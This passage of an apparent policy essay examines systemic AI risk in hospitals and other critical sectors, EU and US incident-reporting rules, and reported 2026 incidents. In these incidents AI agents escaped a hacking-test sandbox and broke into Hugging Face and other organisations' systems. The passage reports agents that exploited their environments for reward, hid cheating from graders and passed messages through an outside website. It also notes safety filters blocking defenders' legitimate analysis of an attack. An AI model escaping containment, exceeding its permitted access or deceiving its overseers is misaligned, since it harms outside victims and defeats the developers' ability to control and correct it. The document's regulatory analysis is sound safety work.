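Demand could be higher than this. Cecchetti and colleagues note that people abandon an algorithm quickly once they see it make mistakes, so hospitals might leave a program that is working properly because a similar one has failed. Banks face the same problem in a panic, but a central bank can create money to lend them, while new data centres can't be built quickly enough to help. Someone would have to decide in advance that hospitals get the remaining capacity before, for example, advertising agencies. Providers could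 write this into their contracts, but they would need to know which of their customers' customers are hospitals.

### Slow updates and urgent patches

A provider can limit the damage from a bad model update by releasing it to a few customers first. A faulty security update in July 2024 stopped millions of computers within hours because so many received it at nearly the same time. Hospitals can also limit the damage by insisting on a fixed version of the model, so that they choose when to switch to a new one.

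Suppose 10 of the 1,000 hospitals install an update at once, 90 more after two days and the other 900 after a week. If the update has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking the letter program, installing it everywhere at once would break the program at two hospitals on average, though the actual number would be either none or all 1,000. If the first ten hospitals always reveal the fault before the others install the update, staging reduces the average to 0.02. But the delay is dangerous when the update repairs a security flaw.

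But the hospitals that wait go without protection for 90 × 2 + 900 × 7, or 6,480 hospital-days. If attackers break into one unprotected hospital in 10,000 each day, the delay causes about 0.65 break-ins on average. If they break into one in 1,000, it causes about 6.5. If a break-in is as bad as a disabled program, staging is better at the lower attack rate and worse at the higher one. These numbers are invented, but AI is making real delays more dangerous by helping people find flaws faster.

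Rushed software fixes can introduce new faults. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can test the fixes, a hospital may have to choose between installing an untested update and leaving a known flaw in place.

Repairs can also fall behind the discovery of flaws. Suppose AI tools find 5,000 flaws in widely used programs, and after some months their maintainers have fixed only 200. Attackers with similar tools may be finding the other 4,800.

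A backlog like this matters for critical sectors because a hospital, for example, can't install a patch that nobody has written. In December, financial authorities heard calls for "quick and dirty" answers to AI-assisted cyberattacks and for action against poor patching by large technology companies (Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*). Until a patch arrives, a hospital can disconnect the vulnerable program from other systems or, if it has rehearsed doing so, switch to manual work.

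### Automatic halts

Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which pause trading in a share when its price moves past a preset limit. The pause gives people time to find out whether the price moved because of real news or a faulty program. Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to make markets react faster, and suggest that circuit breakers may need to cover more of the financial system and act more often. One drawback they mention is that prices can swing more wildly as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

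A letter program could have a similar device that stops it if doctors at one hospital correct 15 letters in a day. Suppose they normally correct 2% of letters, or about six a day in each hospital. Chance alone would trigger the device about once in 800 days at any one hospital, but with 1,000 hospitals there would be roughly one false alarm a day. If a bad update doubled the error rate, fewer than a quarter of the hospitals would reach 15 corrections on the first day. Adding up the corrections from every hospital would reveal the problem, because the total would rise from about 6,000 to about 12,000, far more than chance could explain.

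The provider or the software firm could then stop the program everywhere, but this would cause the same nationwide outage that the hospitals fear. Investors can usually wait an hour to sell a share, but a patient may not be able to wait for a letter, and a program that balances an electricity grid can't simply stop. In these sectors an automatic halt is safe only if the work passes to a backup, such as an older version of the model, a simpler program or a person who is ready to take over.

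### What diversity costs, and who should pay

A regulator could go further and require that hospitals not all use the same model. Suppose the best model fails on 2% of letters and the next best on 5%. If half the hospitals had to use the weaker one, the number of faulty letters would rise from 6,000 a day to 10,500. Patients would be exposed to those extra errors every day to guard against a nationwide failure that might never happen. Keeping the weaker model in reserve avoids most of the extra errors, so requiring a working backup makes more sense here than splitting hospitals between models.

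A second supplier protects against losing the service, but it also creates more to secure. If a hospital sends patients' notes to two suppliers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious data breach, the chance that somebody steals the notes roughly doubles. The hospital also has to test two sets of updates and manage two contracts.

Hospitals left to themselves will probably buy too little protection against outages. Suppose a backup costs a hospital €50,000 a year and prevents an outage that would otherwise happen once in ten years. The outage would cost the hospital €300,000, and cost ambulance services, care homes and family doctors another €400,000. The backup saves the hospital only €30,000 a year on average, so it isn't worth buying for the hospital alone, even though it saves €70,000 a year across all of them.

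European law divides the responsibility differently across sectors. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on the provider of a model. Under DORA, financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, even after regulators designate a supplier as critical. Each approach leaves a gap, because a provider can't rehearse writing letters by hand, and a hospital can't make a provider keep spare computers or release updates in stages.

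Each could reasonably do the work that only it can do, while a public authority keeps the register and decides who gets scarce capacity. One option for the €50,000 is a levy on providers that rises with the number of critical institutions relying on a model, similar to the extra capital that the most important banks must hold. Providers would pass some of the levy on in their prices, which would at least make the most relied-upon models slightly more expensive. A hospital with a tight budget might respond by buying the cheapest model left, so the levy would work better if it paid for the backups.

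Cecchetti and colleagues suggest giving AI providers a financial stake in the outcome, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds. A provider that had to compensate hospitals for an outage would have a strong reason to prevent one. But this requires clear rules about who is legally responsible when AI causes harm, which don't yet exist. Cecchetti and colleagues would also require institutions that use AI to show that they understand the risks.

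Insurance could spread the cost, but Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the risk might then build up among a few insurers. Insurers can normally pay one hospital's claims with premiums from hundreds of others. But an insurer that covered 1,000 hospitals against the failure of a model they all used would receive 1,000 claims on the same day.

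## Reporting serious incidents and responding to them

Backups help a hospital get through a failure, but they don't stop the same failure at the next hospital. To prevent that, somebody has to report what went wrong to people who can act on it, preferably before anyone is hurt. Aviation learned this from a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

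### Accidents that almost happened

The United flight was a *near miss*. Safety-critical industries collect reports of near misses because near misses have the same causes as accidents and are much more common. Suppose an industry averages one major accident and 100 reported near misses a year, and then the danger doubles. Two accidents in the next year would prove little, because an industry that averages one has two or more in about a quarter of years. A rise from 100 reported near misses to 200 would almost certainly not be due to chance, though it could have a harmless explanation, such as staff becoming more willing to report.

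People's willingness to report incidents depends on what happens to them when they do. Since 1976 American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

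National authorities file the entries in the EU's chemical-accident database, which dates from the first Seveso directive, and they include some near misses that they don't have to report. But an authority can report only what a company has told it or an inspector has found, whereas pilots can report incidents to NASA without asking their airline.

Reporting is also meant to hold companies accountable, which can get in the way of learning from incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk AI systems, includes both early warning and provider accountability among the aims of reporting. A company that expects a fine has a reason to describe an event as minor. Aviation deals with this by keeping confidential reports separate from accident investigations and enforcement. Under the AI Act, the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates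 the companies that send them.

### Two days, five, ten or fifteen

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU rules, as quoted by act legal, require serious incidents and possible corrective measures to be reported to the AI Office "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets the deadline in days.

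| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A breach or a power failure must be reported sooner than a death, probably because it may still be spreading and a few days make more difference. The shortest deadline can be hard to apply, though, because two days into a power failure it may still be unclear whether the damage is irreversible.

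The deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from when the harm occurred. If a patient died in January because of a faulty hospital letter, and the company connected the death with its model in June, the ten days would start in June. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even without proof. The company also has to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and make it easier for customers and users to report them.

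The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and what the company is doing or wants the authorities to do. A root-cause analysis, which can follow later, has to describe the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs and failed safeguards behind them. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days after that.

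An incident is "resolved" once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. There is no deadline for resolving an incident, so one could stay open for a year. By then the AI Office would have about a dozen updates but might still lack a full account of the cause.

The European Commission defines a near miss in the Code's glossary as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss alone doesn't require a report, although a report on a serious incident should include any near-miss data that seem connected to it. If one provider's agent almost opened the wrong valve at a fuel depot, that provider would have to consider it, but a rival whose agent runs another depot might never hear of it, a gap much like the one between United and TWA.

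California's law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. California's approach makes more sense in an emergency, because its 24-hour deadline depends on imminent danger, while the Code's deadlines depend on harm already done. If an agent was about to cut off a hospital's electricity, California's 24-hour deadline would apply, but the incident would still be a near miss under the Code.

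### From an ignored alert to a break-in

The first serious test of these rules came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on these models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, apparently to find the answers to the hacking test. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report.

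| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet from the research environment | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity on the internal network | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone had taken over an internal software service, and shut it down | Incident responders |
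| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the break-in with its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' involvement | The public |

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked the company whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the incident three days later, after another alert.

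The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Tampering would have been far worse because a fault planted in a popular model could have reached thousands of products.

For Hugging Face, the events of May and June were near misses. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes them as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". According to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't understand in early July that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Some staff had seen parts of the problem, but nobody with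 the authority to stop the tests had put those parts together.

A stricter reading of the Code might have helped. If the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, even though the victim was OpenAI, the first report would have been due by 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face. The AI Office could hardly have intervened within a day, and it had no enforcement powers yet. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down the chain of events and decide how to respond, perhaps before the tests resumed.

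The incident also supports the Code's rule that the root cause can be reported later. In July, OpenAI treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to models that had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. Training was part of the cause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software was rewarded for finding a way to copy the hidden original. Better network security would have contained the agents in the break-in without changing what they had learned to do.

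### The incidents that nobody reported, or reported late

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. It didn't file a report on at least two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a French-language article of 18 September. In one, agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The other involved RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious allegation.

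Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading isn't obviously wrong, because the Act doesn't specify how severe an event has to be. If the agents only collected public information, the RubyGems incident was at most a near miss. But it happened in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident, and both involved OpenAI's agents and another organisation's systems. A regulator that had received a report of it might have asked how the agents got onto the internet.

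Anthropic also had an incident, in which one of its Claude models reached the internet during a test and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Two leading companies with separate models and test environments therefore had the same kind of failure in the same year. This makes it harder to blame the Hugging Face break-in on one company's mistakes, and it strengthens the case for companies to share information about near misses.

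In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Code wouldn't necessarily have shortened that delay. Its deadlines start when the company learns of its model's involvement, which can be long after the event. Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the AI Act, so Australia would have heard only if one of them had passed the report on. Commitment 9 doesn't require a company to tell the victim either, although data-protection laws and contracts may. For the owner of a hacked computer, that notice is the most urgent report, because only the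 owner can change the passwords and check what is missing.

### Which definitions did the incidents meet?

The Act's definition of a serious incident, as DLA Piper quotes it, doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. A breach counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property. The Code does list breaches and sets a deadline for reporting them, but where the Code and the Act conflict, the Act's definition prevails. The table gives rough judgements about how each incident fits.

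| Incident | Listed harm under the Act | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Critical safety incident in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguably, as harm to property | Yes | Doubtful |
| Three organisations, Anthropic | Depends on the damage | Probably | Doubtful |
| Australian Medicare portal | Doubtful, if the effects were minor | Arguable | Doubtful |
| RubyGems | Probably not, on OpenAI's account | Disputed | Probably not |

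Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but one of its commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. This may matter a good deal, because OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the reporting duty didn't apply if the research model had acted alone.

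The incident doesn't seem to meet California's thresholds for harm, since nobody was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The only other rule that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI found that some of the models had tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, in a test designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. A prosecutor would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

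California's law covers a model while its developer is still building and testing it, but mostly excludes incidents in which nobody gets hurt. The EU's law has a much lower threshold for harm, but may not apply to a model that is still in development.

### The Commission asks questions

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. A company has to answer such a request, and the Commission can fine it for supplying wrong or misleading information.

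Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that the Commission had sent the first requests to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. Stanciuc adds that the Commission asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

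On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies, which was still the case on 6 December. An investigation could end with a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales.

One defence available to the companies is timing. The duties on systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but the provision on fines took effect only in August 2026, after OpenAI had stopped the tests. The Commission may therefore find it easier to penalise a weakness that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment, than the break-in itself.

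### Does the Act cover a model in the laboratory?

The companies' main defence is likely to be that the law doesn't apply to research and testing. The Act has three provisions on this:

- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
- Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
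- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

Lawyers who rely on these provisions have a strong case on the wording, at least for OpenAI's research model. The model wasn't on the market, OpenAI never meant to sell it, and the agents escaped during a test of what they could do.

The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't seem to apply, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI wasn't trying to test anything on Hugging Face. The wording therefore seems to have the strange result that the Act covers a planned trial on a volunteer's computer but not an unplanned attack on a stranger's.

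The Commission has a better argument about models already on the market, because testing GPT-5.6 Sol after its release isn't testing "before" it is on the market. The provider of such a model has to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the agents' escape is evidence that OpenAI misjudged what its models could do and how well it could contain them, wherever the escape took place.

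Signatories of the Code, including both companies, also recognise that the duty covers development "before and after" a model goes on the market. This makes it awkward for them to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's authority. But the Code doesn't settle the question, because it is voluntary and can't widen the law, and a company can withdraw its signature. If the Commission fines either company, the EU's courts will probably have to decide.

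The exemption is reasonable because a university group that trains an experimental model shouldn't need a risk officer and a Model Report before it has anything to release. In 2023, lawmakers could reasonably assume that a model in a laboratory was harmless to outsiders, but that assumption no longer holds for models that can escape on their own. The Seveso rules on chemical hazards, by contrast, apply once a site holds enough of a dangerous substance, whether or not the operator has sold any. A similar rule for AI could exempt small experiments but cover tests of the most capable models, because developers deliberately switch off safeguards in those tests.

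### Switching a model off

If the AI Office's evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. It can also ask for stronger steps. *Restriction* limits who can get the model. *Withdrawal* stops the provider from supplying it to anyone new. *Recall* also takes it away from those who already have it, by disabling it or taking it out of service.

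All three are technically simple for a model that runs only on the provider's computers, but they still take time, since the provider has to find every active copy. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but it found another version still running inside the company and stopped it on 29 July.

Developers cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because each car has a number and a registered owner, and because the owner gains nothing by keeping bad brakes. No register records who has a copy of the weights. Anyone can copy the file in an afternoon, change it and pass it on under another name. The model also runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off remotely. Websites can remove the file and cloud companies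 can refuse to run it, but neither step affects a copy on a private computer.

How much it matters that some copies of a faulty model stay in use depends on the danger. If 100,000 organisations had downloaded a model that sometimes misread fuel gauges, and 99% of them deleted it after a warning, accidents would fall by about 99%. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the remaining 1,000 copies would be nearly as dangerous as 100,000, because the few people who wanted the weapon would be the least likely to delete the model. The authorities would then need other defences, such as checking orders for dangerous genetic material or, for a model that could help with cyberattacks, repairing the software flaws it can exploit.

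Open weights can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reports. The filters presumably couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face used open models instead. OpenAI (2026) later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions, but by then the break-in was over. Providers could vet hospitals, power companies and other likely targets in advance, so that these organisations don't have to apply for access during an attack.

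Recalling a model can itself cause an emergency. If the Commission had the letter-writing model switched off on a Friday evening, the 1,000 hospitals would face the same outage they had feared from a technical fault. Giving them a week to move to a backup would be safer if the model makes occasional mistakes, but a week could be too long if attackers are using it to break into the hospitals' computers. The provider could also cut off only the dangerous uses and leave the letters running, but it would need to know which customers are hospitals and to have tested beforehand that it can separate them.

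Whoever decides whether to stop a test has to do so with incomplete information, possibly at night. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the test continue. A fuel depot normally has written instructions for such a moment, including a gauge reading above which the operator must stop the flow without asking anyone. A comparable rule for tests of dangerous abilities would be to stop whenever an agent reaches a network it isn't supposed to reach, and to restart only after someone senior has approved it in writing. This rule would sometimes interrupt a test unnecessarily and delay research by hours or days, but under it OpenAI would have stopped the tests in May.
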